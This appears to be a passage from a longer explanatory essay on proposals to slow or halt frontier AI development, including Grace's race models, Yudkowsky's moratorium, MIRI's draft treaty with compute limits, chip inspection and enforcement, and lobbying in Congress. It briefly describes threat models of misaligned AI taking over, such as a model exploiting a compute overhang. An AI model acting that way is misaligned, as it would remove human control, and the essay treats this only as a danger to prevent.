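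Even without opposition, people can be slow to develop something useful. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. About 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930 alone. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think.

Her best example is the genetic modification of humans. Countries have mostly refrained from it without a treaty, even though it might give them an advantage. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of embryos that became babies. But a government would wait twenty years for any benefit from genetically enhanced children, whereas an AI company can earn money from a better model within months.

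Nuclear power is a more worrying example because, as a commenter noted, the world held back power stations while it went on building weapons. If AI followed the same course, people would give up much of its peaceful use and still face the military systems. The strep A case has a similar problem, since a ban that led to so many deaths is a poor argument for restraint. But it does show that governments can hold back valuable work for decades, which is enough for Grace to rebut the claim that they can't.

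### Is AI really an arms race?

The most common objection was that if careful developers or democracies slowed down, China or a reckless company would win. Grace replies that an arms race is a particular kind of game, and that AI may be a different one. Suppose each of two sides can build or refrain, that building costs one unit, and that a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. In a "suicide race", everyone loses ten units if anyone builds. Her third version gives an even chance of either result:

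| | Neither builds | One builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 each | Builder +9, other −10 | −1 each |
| Suicide race | 0 each | Builder −11, other −10 | −11 each |
| Even chance of destruction | 0 each | Builder −1, other −10 | −6 each |

Whatever the other side does, building is better in the arms race and worse in the suicide race. With an even chance of destruction, each side should do what the other does, so neither has a reason to build if it trusts the other to refrain.

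These payoffs imply that a side should always build when the chance of destruction is below 45 per cent and never when it is above 90 per cent. Grace made the numbers up and says extinction would be far worse than ten times the cost of building AI. If extinction is a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the 45 per cent threshold falls to about 8 per cent. In surveys, the median machine learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10 per cent, so even on that estimate it isn't obvious that racing is wise.

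Grace also made a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, the rival puts everything into speed, and your safety work helps the rival half as much as it helps you. In the model, your best choice is to put everything into safety, which most people would probably not expect. Getting the rival halfway to a safe system is worth more than your lost chance of winning.

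All this works only if both sides see the danger. A LessWrong commenter observed that developers repeatedly choose whether to make an AI slightly better than the last one, rather than making a single choice about whether to build a lethal machine. Each step usually goes well, and nobody knows which one would be lethal. If 99 laboratories think the next step is too dangerous and one disagrees, that one can take it.

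Grace would answer that people are easier to convince than rationalists suppose. She had discussed AI risk with Uber drivers and a make-up artist with little trouble. But a reader on the EA Forum reported that their friends and family thought they were crazy. Another commenter argued that officials and their scientific advisers mattered more than drivers. After Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, President Obama's administration had asked advisers about the danger and concluded that it wasn't an immediate threat. On this view, advocates needed better evidence and more support from scientists before they could expect a slowdown.

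### What a delay is worth

Some people thought delaying AI was futile because everyone would die a few years later anyway. Grace answers that a one-year delay gives eight billion people another year to do something useful, even if hardly any of them work on AI. Alliances and public opinion can also change, as public opinion did within weeks in February 2020, so a short delay might lead to a longer one. She also thinks regulators could slow AI without understanding it, since ill-informed rules often slow things down. That is probably true, but such rules could also obstruct safety research and useful medical AI.

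Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that a slowdown could create an overhang, a stock of computing power and better methods that developers aren't yet fully using. If a rule limited training for five years while chips and algorithms kept improving, developers could leap to a much more capable model when the rule ended, without having studied the ones in between. A misaligned AI that appeared then would have far more computing power available and could take over more easily.

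Shah also expected restrictions to hurt careful developers most. The public might demand limits on companies that say they are building AGI, which tend to have safety teams, and overlook companies that describe the same technology as a powerful tool. He added that his time was limited and he preferred to spend it on alignment.

His point about careful developers is strongest against voluntary restraint and badly worded laws. It is weaker against a limit on training computation, which applies to a large model whatever its maker calls it. The overhang is harder to avoid, because a government would also have to restrict chips and keep tightening the limit as algorithms improved.

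*AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the EA Forum, raises a different objection, that halting the development of better models might return alignment research to the conditions it faced before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they mostly worked on theory and toy experiments, with poor results. But during a pause today, researchers could still experiment on existing models, which their predecessors in 2015 didn't have.

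Grace mentions several arguments that fast progress is safer and says they "could basically all go either way". Her essay did more to persuade people to consider slowing AI than to settle whether they should. One LessWrong reader later recalled a large shift in strategy, including their own, around the time it came out. They also worried that campaigners had since become too rhetorical and too ready to forget how much humanity owes to technology.

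### Six months or indefinitely?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month before Grace's essay, and GPT-4 in March 2023. MIRI's staff already expected human-level AI fairly soon, but these models were better than some of them had expected. They now thought it more likely that developers could build a world-destroying AI with few or no further advances in algorithms. That made regulation easier to imagine than in 2010, when MIRI had suspected that AI required a new insight. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate of the time until AGI was nine years, and the mean was 14.6 years, raised by one outlier of 52.

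In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause would be better than none, but he refused to sign because he believed the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

He published his own demands in TIME magazine on 29 March. Yudkowsky (2023), in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, argued that making superhuman AI safe could easily take 30 years, half as long as AI researchers had needed to reach the systems of the day. They would also have to succeed on the first critical try, since everyone would be dead if they failed. He wanted governments to:

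- stop all new large training runs, worldwide and indefinitely, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces;
- shut down the large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that developers use to train AI;
- limit the computing power anyone may use for training, and lower the limit as algorithms improve;
- track every GPU sold;
- destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike if necessary.

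Yudkowsky might have allowed AI for biology alone, if it wasn't trained on internet text and couldn't talk or plan, but he would have dropped even that exception if it complicated matters. The letter was much milder, and would have left existing data centres running and limited only the next generation of models. Yudkowsky's falling limit and chip tracking would also partly deal with Shah's overhang, though new algorithms could still accumulate.

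### The argument about airstrikes

Yudkowsky wrote that governments should fear a violation of the moratorium more than "a shooting conflict between nations". He also wrote that countries with nuclear weapons should accept some risk of nuclear war to reduce the risk of large training runs. He wasn't proposing nuclear strikes on data centres, although some readers thought he was.

In 2006 he had said that halting a technology was impossible because it tends to need everyone's agreement. But a coalition that is strong enough, and willing to destroy other countries' data centres, can impose a halt without those countries' consent, so the plan depends more on the power of its supporters than on unanimity.

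On the EA Forum, one reader of Yudkowsky's article objected that attacking countries that hadn't signed went well beyond enforcing a treaty. Another replied that members of the treaty against biological weapons might also use force against a country outside it that openly made them, after diplomacy and sanctions had failed. A third mentioned Israel's airstrikes on a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007, neither of which led to a full war. But Israel, unlike its targets, had nuclear weapons, and a commenter noted that nobody was suggesting bombing Russia for what it was doing at the time.

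The hardest case for Yudkowsky's plan is a nuclear power that refuses to join. If that country doesn't believe the coalition will attack, the coalition must either back down, which leaves the AI running, or attack and risk a nuclear war. A country that takes the danger of AI seriously enough to believe the threat may not need to be threatened. A commenter who thought the chance of doom was below 20 per cent called the plan "absolutely insane", but conceded that it made sense for someone who put the chance above 99 per cent.

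In an addendum the next day, Yudkowsky said that laws and treaties always depend on force, and that writers shouldn't hide this from readers. He has a point, and his openness let people see the downside of his proposal. But it also led many of them to argue about bombs instead of the moratorium.

The article reached many more people than LessWrong had. It was TIME's most visited page for a week, according to MIRI, and it came up at a White House press briefing. One EA Forum member showed it to four friends outside the movement. The first couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone but favoured slowing down drastically because experts were worried. The second wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought.

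### MIRI's new order of priorities

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained its change of strategy in January 2024, although it had begun the year before. MIRI now had three objectives:

- Policy, to make it more likely that major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it out of dangerous hands.
- Communications, to explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly in support of the policy work.
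- Research, including some alignment work and some research to support the other two.

Bourgon expected policy and communications to matter more than research, mainly because MIRI had even less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public and officials had been more receptive than it expected. Leading scientists and the heads of AI companies had signed a statement about extinction. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the chance that AI leads to a doomsday scenario.

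He thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work. If governments weren't ready for a moratorium, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to later stop a dangerous project or the whole field. This is a sensible fallback because a government can prepare to intervene without first agreeing that it should.

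MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the balance of hope similarly. On 29 May, MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy under the heading "The Objective: Shut it Down". It now wanted to convince major powers to stop frontier AI development worldwide, and believed nothing less would prevent disaster.

Nothing in Bourgon's explanation suggests that MIRI had changed its mind about whether political argument damages reasoning. MIRI also still thought humanity needed alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares thought people should first find ways to make humans more intelligent, perhaps by copying minds into computers, and leave alignment to those smarter people, so a halt would have to last long enough for that.

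One MIRI staff member dissented in a note to the update. They thought MIRI's strength was still research, and that technical work on safety standards would do more to persuade scientific advisers and AI companies than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. They also expected that influencing the companies would achieve more than regulation over the next one to three years. An outside commenter predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research.

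MIRI went ahead anyway. Later in 2024, a member of its new communications team said in reply to a post by Roko on the EA Forum that MIRI had also set up a technical governance research team and was doing much less alignment work than before. Its charity status limited its work in Washington.

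## How would an international ban on frontier training work?

An international ban would work mainly by controlling computer chips. In the most detailed proposal, from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, the United States and China lead a coalition that forbids large training runs, puts most AI chips under inspection, and outlaws research that would make training cheaper. Inspectors could probably enforce the limits at large data centres. They would struggle to find small hidden clusters and to police research, and the ban can't last unless they do both.

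*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles of draft treaty text with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues republished it in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI. The treaty covers most of what Yudkowsky demanded in TIME in 2023, but it would leave data centres running, including the large ones he wanted to shut down. People could keep using existing models, such as the 2025 versions of ChatGPT. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses and expect negotiators to revise them.

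### Who would join, and who would decide?

The agreement starts with the United States and China because most frontier developers work there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but let everyone else continue, others might catch up in a couple of years. So the two would offer other countries security and access to AI chips if they joined, and impose sanctions on those that refused.

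An Executive Council, at first made up of just these two countries, would govern by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under it would keep the registers, organise inspections and update the technical rules, but either council member could veto its decisions. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but has an unusual diplomatic position, so it would declare itself bound and admit inspectors without signing, as it already does for nuclear safeguards.

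An earlier draft by MIRI's staff, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, has a more conventional 15-seat council that includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and mostly decides by majority vote. The two-member council better reflects which countries hold power, but its inspection rule has a serious flaw. A country that suspects cheating can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice, but the council must approve each one by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory.

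The idea comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The paper predicts that both powers would keep spying on each other, and vetoing an inspection would itself look suspicious. But the agreement is supposed to prevent suspicions from going uninspected, so negotiators would need to remove this veto.

### Which training runs would be illegal?

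The rules depend on how many operations a training run uses:

- Up to 10^22, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must show inspectors all the code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal, although the technical body may make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
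- For models that existed before the agreement, further training of more than 10^23 is illegal.

The separate limit for old models exists because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Many had released the weights, the numbers that make up a model, so anyone can keep a copy. Governments can't recall those copies, but they can try to limit how much people improve them.

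A limit of 10^24 operations is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and those laws only impose duties on developers. According to MIRI's *Summary*, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations by 2025. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They also expect better methods to make a model of this size more capable by the time an agreement takes effect.

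Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already proposed banning AI systems trained with more than 10^24 operations and regulating those above 10^21. He counted 32-bit operations, while MIRI's team counts 16-bit operations or their equivalent, so the two limits aren't quite the same. The larger difference is that Miotti would have banned possession and use as well as training, which would have affected the public much more. Training GPT-4 took about twenty times his limit, so people would have had to stop using it within months of its release.

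### How long would a small cluster take?

The agreement's unit of computing power is the H100, a chip made by Nvidia. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Very few individuals own that much computing power, but MIRI compares it to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

One H100 can do 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about twice as many 8-bit operations, which are less precise. Under the agreement, each 8-bit operation counts in full. If the chips run at half their maximum speed, which the authors call realistic but optimistic, sixteen of them perform 16 × 1,980 trillion × 0.5 operations a second, or about 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate they reach 10^22 operations in about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.

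The same calculation gives the other times below. The DeepSeek-V3 figure is the authors' estimate, and the GPT-4 figure is the usual outside estimate.

| Size of training run | 16 H100s, 8-bit | 16 H100s, 16-bit | 1,000 H100s, 8-bit | 100,000 H100s, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 (needs permission) | 7.3 days | 15 days | 2.8 hours | 1.7 minutes |
| 10^23 (limit for old models) | 73 days | 146 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |
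| 10^24 (limit for new models) | 2 years | 4 years | 12 days | 2.8 hours |
| 3 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | 6 years | 12 years | 35 days | 8.4 hours |
| 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 40 years | 80 years | 234 days | 2.3 days |

Sixteen chips are therefore a poor way to break the ban on new models. A cheater would need two years to complete a training run a third the size of DeepSeek-V3's. Other published models took even more compute. Scher and colleagues estimate about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B.

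The limit for old models is much easier to break. Someone with a downloaded model and half a million dollars' worth of chips could pass 10^23 in 73 days without having to register the chips. The authors give times for 10^22 and 10^24 in their commentary, but not for 10^23. They say the registration threshold might have to fall to eight chips, which would double the time to nearly five months.

The lower limit would also affect ordinary research. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, a run of 10^22 operations costs about $8,400, which a university group can afford. Many academics would need approval for an experiment of this size from two inspectors, foreign or domestic, and either could refuse.

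### Finding the chips

Governments would look for the largest clusters first. In the paper's timetable, inspectors start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Reaching the rest, down to 16, takes two years. This contradicts the treaty text, which gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit. Two years is more believable because, according to the paper, clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Most AI chips are in a few very large facilities, so the first steps would cover most of the world's supply.

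Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do. To move the chips again, they would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. To find undeclared clusters, governments would check sales records, electricity use and satellite images, interview technicians, and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

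Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. This is one of the more practical parts of the plan because few companies are involved. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. China has its own emerging supply chain, which makes tracking harder. Countries outside the agreement would get no chips, and the council could limit the number produced each year.

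Miotti's draft leaves most of this for later. Countries would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate in good faith to create an inspection agency. Such a treaty is easier to sign, but a government that suspects its rival of lying has little reason to trust the rival's report.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a chip, they must make sure that its owner is using it to run a finished model and not to train a new one. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work to see if the results match. With 2025 methods, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so connecting them with slow cables would prevent large-scale training but still let finished models run. If inspectors couldn't be sure what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them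 off.

Scher and colleagues want monitoring built into the chips, but they think secure versions are another two to five years away. Until then, people would have to do the monitoring on site. Military and intelligence data centres could have less intrusive checks, which would make the agreement easier for generals to accept but would also make cheating at those sites easier.

The agreement mostly leaves the use of existing models alone, based on a judgement in August 2025 that they weren't obviously able to do much to advance AI research themselves. That judgement is now more than a year old, and if it no longer holds, a country could obey every training limit and still use its permitted chips to have AI systems look for better training methods. Inspectors would then have to monitor what people ask models to do, which is more intrusive and may not be possible.

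### Could someone train a model in secret?

By the paper's own estimate, smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A secret project with 1,000 of them, one per cent of the lower figure, could reach 10^24 operations in 12 days. The chips would use about 700 kilowatts, which could easily pass for a factory's power use.

Scher and colleagues answer that a secret project has to escape several kinds of detection at once. The people who sold the chips or installed the cooling could expose it, and any of its researchers might report it because they don't want to help cause human extinction. This is persuasive for a project the size of today's leading companies, but less so for one with 1,000 chips and a few dozen loyal staff. The low limit offers some protection, since a project that narrowly exceeds it would probably produce a model weaker than those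 already in public use. The danger comes from a secret project that continues well beyond the limit, or one that has much better methods than anyone else.

A country could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors. With 100,000 H100s in a single data centre, it could finish a run of 10^26 operations, a hundred times the limit, in about 12 days. Nobody knows whether such a run would be dangerous, but other governments would have less than two weeks to find out and respond.

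Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would lengthen this period to perhaps a decade. The paper rejects this because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. It mentions a less drastic option, in which America and China install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips. Without something like this, it is hard to see how diplomacy could work in the time available.

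### Why would research have to stop too?

A limit on computation would go out of date as training methods improve, as the thresholds already in law do. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run of 10^22 operations would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 today. Sixteen unregistered chips could complete that run in a week. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven when it appeared.

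To deal with this, Miotti proposed meetings at least once a year to review the limit, which he expected to fall over time. But inspectors would also have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. To keep the same control over what people can build, a registration limit of 16 chips would have to fall to five after one year and fewer than two a year later. Eventually governments would need to inspect home computers, which MIRI's team considers impractical and wrong.

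Under the ban, the technical body would decide which research is prohibited and which may continue under supervision. The restrictions would cover research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods of training across scattered small clusters, and improvements in AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal, but this distinction would be hard to apply because a better way to train a medical model may also work on a general one.

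To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. Governments could plausibly track that many people, but about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. The authors concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work unnoticed on a different kind of AI.

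They reply that most researchers obey the law and want normal careers, so progress would slow dramatically if nobody could publish the work, get funding for it or test it on a large cluster. This is probably right, and even partial success would help a lot. If the yearly improvement fell from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.3, it would take over 17 years, instead of four, before a run of 10^22 could match today's 10^24. But progress would not stop permanently, and the ban would do little about a sudden discovery.

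American courts might also reject the research ban. The paper cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on hydrogen bomb design. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule, so nobody knows if such secrecy is compatible with freedom of speech. AI would be a harder case, since people have been publishing the research openly for decades. Confiscating chips is legally simpler, because the Constitution allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays the owner.

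### What would happen to countries that refuse?

A country that didn't join would first lose access to AI chips. If any country, member or not, seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and appeal to the UN Security Council. If that failed, or in an emergency, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to limit the harm to civilians, publish its reasons, and stop once the danger had passed. It could not annex territory or overthrow the government. The council would review the attack afterwards, and the other members would agree not to retaliate.

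Yudkowsky's 2023 article proposed the same last resort, but without these restrictions. Scher and colleagues say they made theirs explicit because a threat deters better when everybody knows about it.

They justify it by the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run isn't an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members can promise not to object if others bomb their data centres, but they can't make that promise for a country that never signed.

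The commentary's examples are the Stuxnet computer virus that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, so these examples don't show how Yudkowsky's plan would handle its hardest case, a nuclear power that refuses to join. If China or the United States cheated, the council couldn't declare a violation without that country's consent. Each country would have to rely on its own spies and on the other's fear of what it might do.

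### How would the limits change, and when would the halt end?

The head of the technical body could tighten a limit immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The paper's argument for requiring consensus on the council is that it prevents one government from weakening the agreement under pressure from industry. The same rule lets one government block a stricter limit. If a new method made runs of 10^23 dangerous, either China or the United States could let the emergency limit expire by withholding approval.

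The halt has no end date. The commentary on the treaty articles suggests lifting it once alignment researchers have had years of success, experts agree that the methods work on superintelligence, and governments can control misuse. A single AI project under global monitoring would then go ahead cautiously. The articles themselves contain none of this and don't specify who would decide whether the conditions had been met. Miotti's treaty text does include a condition, which allows the new agency to lift the ban if it has compelling evidence that it can build such systems safely. This condition is also vague, but it makes the agency responsible for the decision.

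Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment will be. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and might still be too short, so they designed an agreement that can last for decades and that leaders can end sooner. That is a good reason not to set a date, but two rivals would still have to agree that the danger is over. A government that expected its rival to win a renewed race would have an incentive to keep judging the evidence insufficient.

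Some people hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. The authors think this might work if done with far more caution than companies show today, but they wouldn't rely on it. A system too weak to be dangerous may also be too weak to solve the problem, and a more capable one might already need to be aligned before anyone could trust its answers.

A member could leave after 12 months' notice, compared with six under Miotti's draft. It would first have to hand over or disable its registered clusters and chip-making equipment, and other countries could still attack it if it restarted. A government that wanted to race would be unlikely to give notice on these terms. The authors acknowledge that North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its bombs despite the sanctions that followed.

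### What could earlier treaties verify?

The commentary gives a precedent for nearly every article. It adds that precedents show countries can agree to such terms, but don't guarantee that the terms will work for AI. A more useful test is whether anyone could measure what the old treaties limited.

Countries have been able to verify treaty limits on large physical objects. The START I treaty of 1991 limited American and Soviet missiles and bombers, which satellites can photograph, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in its first few years. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors waited outside former missile factories and could weigh or sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. These methods are good models for monitoring big data centres and chip factories.

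Nuclear inspectors have a harder job, and they do it with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. But the materials they look for are radioactive, whereas a chip training an illegal model looks the same as one answering questions about cooking. AI inspectors would have to examine the computation itself, and the technology for that is still immature.

The limit on operations most resembles the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Instruments in other countries could estimate the size of a test from the tremor, but the two sides still argued about the readings and didn't bring the treaty into force until 1990. A training run produces no tremor, so its size can't be estimated this way. An earlier treaty, in 1963, had left out underground tests because they were difficult to detect from abroad. An AI treaty that left out whatever was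 difficult to detect would limit large clusters but not small ones or research. MIRI's team can't leave those out, because better methods would make the small clusters dangerous.

The closest comparison for the research ban is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975, which the paper mentions mainly for its review conferences. Biological weapons research needs only modest laboratories and looks much like medical research. The convention has no inspectors, and after joining it the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The defection supports the paper's confidence in whistleblowers, but the case also shows that a large secret project can last for well over a decade.

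If MIRI is right about superintelligence, an AI treaty would also need a better record than the nuclear one, because a single failure would be enough to kill everyone. Many experts consider the Non-Proliferation Treaty a success even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons, because many more countries might have done so without it.

### How does a halt compare with the alternatives?

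Two of the agreement's authors had compared it with other paths six months earlier. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four:

- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the means to stop AI development and eventually use them.
- **US National Project:** the American government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide.
- **Light-Touch:** private companies continue with little regulation, much as they do today.
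- **Threat of Sabotage:** countries slow one another down by threatening to wreck any project that gets too far ahead.

They rated the danger of each path as follows. "Lock-in" means a harmful system that becomes permanent, such as a global dictatorship.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
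| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

People who favour the first path made these judgements, and their low rating for war is doubtful. The November agreement lets its members attack data centres in countries that haven't joined, the same threat that the sabotage path relies on, so war is unlikely only if nearly every powerful country joins willingly.

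One objection to a ban is that it would give governments too much power. Officials would know where every large cluster was, read training data, and follow scientists from job to job, all of which would be useful to a dictator. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is far worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might give between one and ten people unrivalled power. But Barnett and Scher gave the halt and today's light regulation the same medium rating for lock-in. They also thought light regulation wouldn't last, and if it is likely to turn into a national project, the rating is compatible with the reply. The agreement's own powers would still be a danger, which Scher and colleagues address only briefly, with suggestions such as narrow legal authority and more openness.

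A newer proposal would slow AI development without stopping it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario meant as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, companies would build superintelligence in 2030 if left alone, but the United States and China agree on a slowdown that they can verify, which delays superintelligence until 2040.

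According to Axios' *First look*, companies in several countries would keep building larger models, but slowly, and would publish everything except the weights so that outsiders could check their safety work. Semafor describes the plan as a temporary pause. However, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), economic growth still roughly doubles every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

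Kokotajlo's group wants companies to share their research methods, while MIRI's team would make it illegal to publish many of them. Openness lets more people find mistakes, but it also helps anyone with a hidden cluster. The underlying disagreement is about whether developers can see danger coming. If developers can learn enough from each model to foresee the dangers of the next, continuing carefully can teach people a lot about alignment and bring the economic benefits sooner. MIRI's team thinks nobody can reliably tell in advance when a model will become dangerous, so continuing slowly may only delay the disaster.

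### What if governments don't want it?

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. They think it would if leaders understood the risk, because even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is far higher than any regulator would accept from a nuclear power station. The comparison is fair, but it assumes the 10 per cent figure, which is disputed. A leader could understand the argument and still think the chance is one in ten thousand, or that a rival would cheat.

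MIRI adds that many policies have no support until a sudden change, such as a crisis or a near miss, so it wants a text ready in advance. It also sketches a gradual route to an agreement. America and China would first promise not to start AI cyberattacks on each other's power grids and hospitals, and would begin tracking their own chips. Later they would set up direct lines between officials and warn each other of large training runs. They would then start to negotiate limits and test inspection methods together.

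This is how arms control has usually developed, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument. The authors warn that with every year of delay, more chips spread around the world and secret government projects become more likely, and building trust slowly could take many years. The early steps are still worth taking, because both Kokotajlo's slowdown and MIRI's halt would require governments to know where the chips are and to have inspection methods that work.

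## How have rationalists tried to influence policy?

MIRI admits that its draft treaty needs political will that doesn't exist. Since 2023 rationalists and their allies have tried to create some by advising senators, lobbying, publishing a popular book and giving money to candidates. They have got meetings fairly easily but have had much more trouble getting laws passed. ControlAI has collected public endorsements from more than 125 British lawmakers. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a lobby group in Washington, improved three draft bills, but none of them passed and the group then ran out of money. Carrick Flynn and Alex Bores, the two best-known congressional candidates with support from these circles, both lost their primaries.

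### MIRI's advice to the Senate

In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of closed meetings called the AI Insight Forums. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, took part in the eighth, held on 6 December, on "doomsday scenarios". Other guests included a technology specialist from the AFL-CIO, America's largest trade union federation, and a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (Axios, 2023), a venture capital firm that later helped finance Leading the Future, the network that campaigns for lighter AI rules.

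In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) argued that developers would probably soon build AI that surpasses people at most cognitive tasks, and that people would lose control of it if developers built it with anything like their current understanding. He also told the senators that existing AI systems were not an existential threat. To show that AI already affected ordinary people, he mentioned his wife, whose digital design business might soon fail because of image generators.

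He first recommended steps Congress could take at once. It could require companies to test their models for dangerous abilities and report the results to the government's new AI Safety Institute. It could also set up a registry of advanced chips that records each chip's location, owner and purpose, and spend more on catching chip smugglers. Ideally, a new office would then license frontier development. Eventually, he wanted the United States to lead a coalition of countries that pledge not to build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. These countries would keep frontier chips in a limited number of monitored clusters, with no exceptions for armed forces.

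MIRI's treaty team worked out much the same plan in detail two years later, but Bourgon's version was milder. He specified no limit on training computation and didn't mention airstrikes. A senator who thought extinction was far-fetched could still have supported the chip registry as a way to enforce export controls on China.

Schumer called the drafting of comprehensive, bipartisan AI legislation "exceedingly ambitious", according to Fortune (2023), and Congress hasn't passed any. Jason Green-Lowe, who was by then lobbying Congress on behalf of CAIP, complained that Congress spent much of the next two years on two non-binding reports. By his account, the reports used the words "existential" and "alignment" only in two footnotes, which dismissed the danger as lacking rigorous evidence. Bourgon presented MIRI's views to some of the most powerful people in the Senate, but there is little sign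 that they acted on them.

### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP was the most direct attempt by rationalists to lobby Congress. It began in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. Thomas Larsen, its first chief executive, had done alignment research at MIRI. His successor, Green-Lowe, a product safety lawyer, says he has been a rationalist and an effective altruist for 15 years. According to the group's launch post, its first funding came from private donors and Lightspeed Grants, a fund run by the team behind LessWrong. The people who maintained the forum's rule against election talk were therefore helping to fund a lobby group, which suggests that they saw the rule as a way to protect the site and didn't object to politics elsewhere.

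Unlike MIRI, CAIP chose a legal form that let it lobby freely and endorse candidates, though its donors got no tax deduction.

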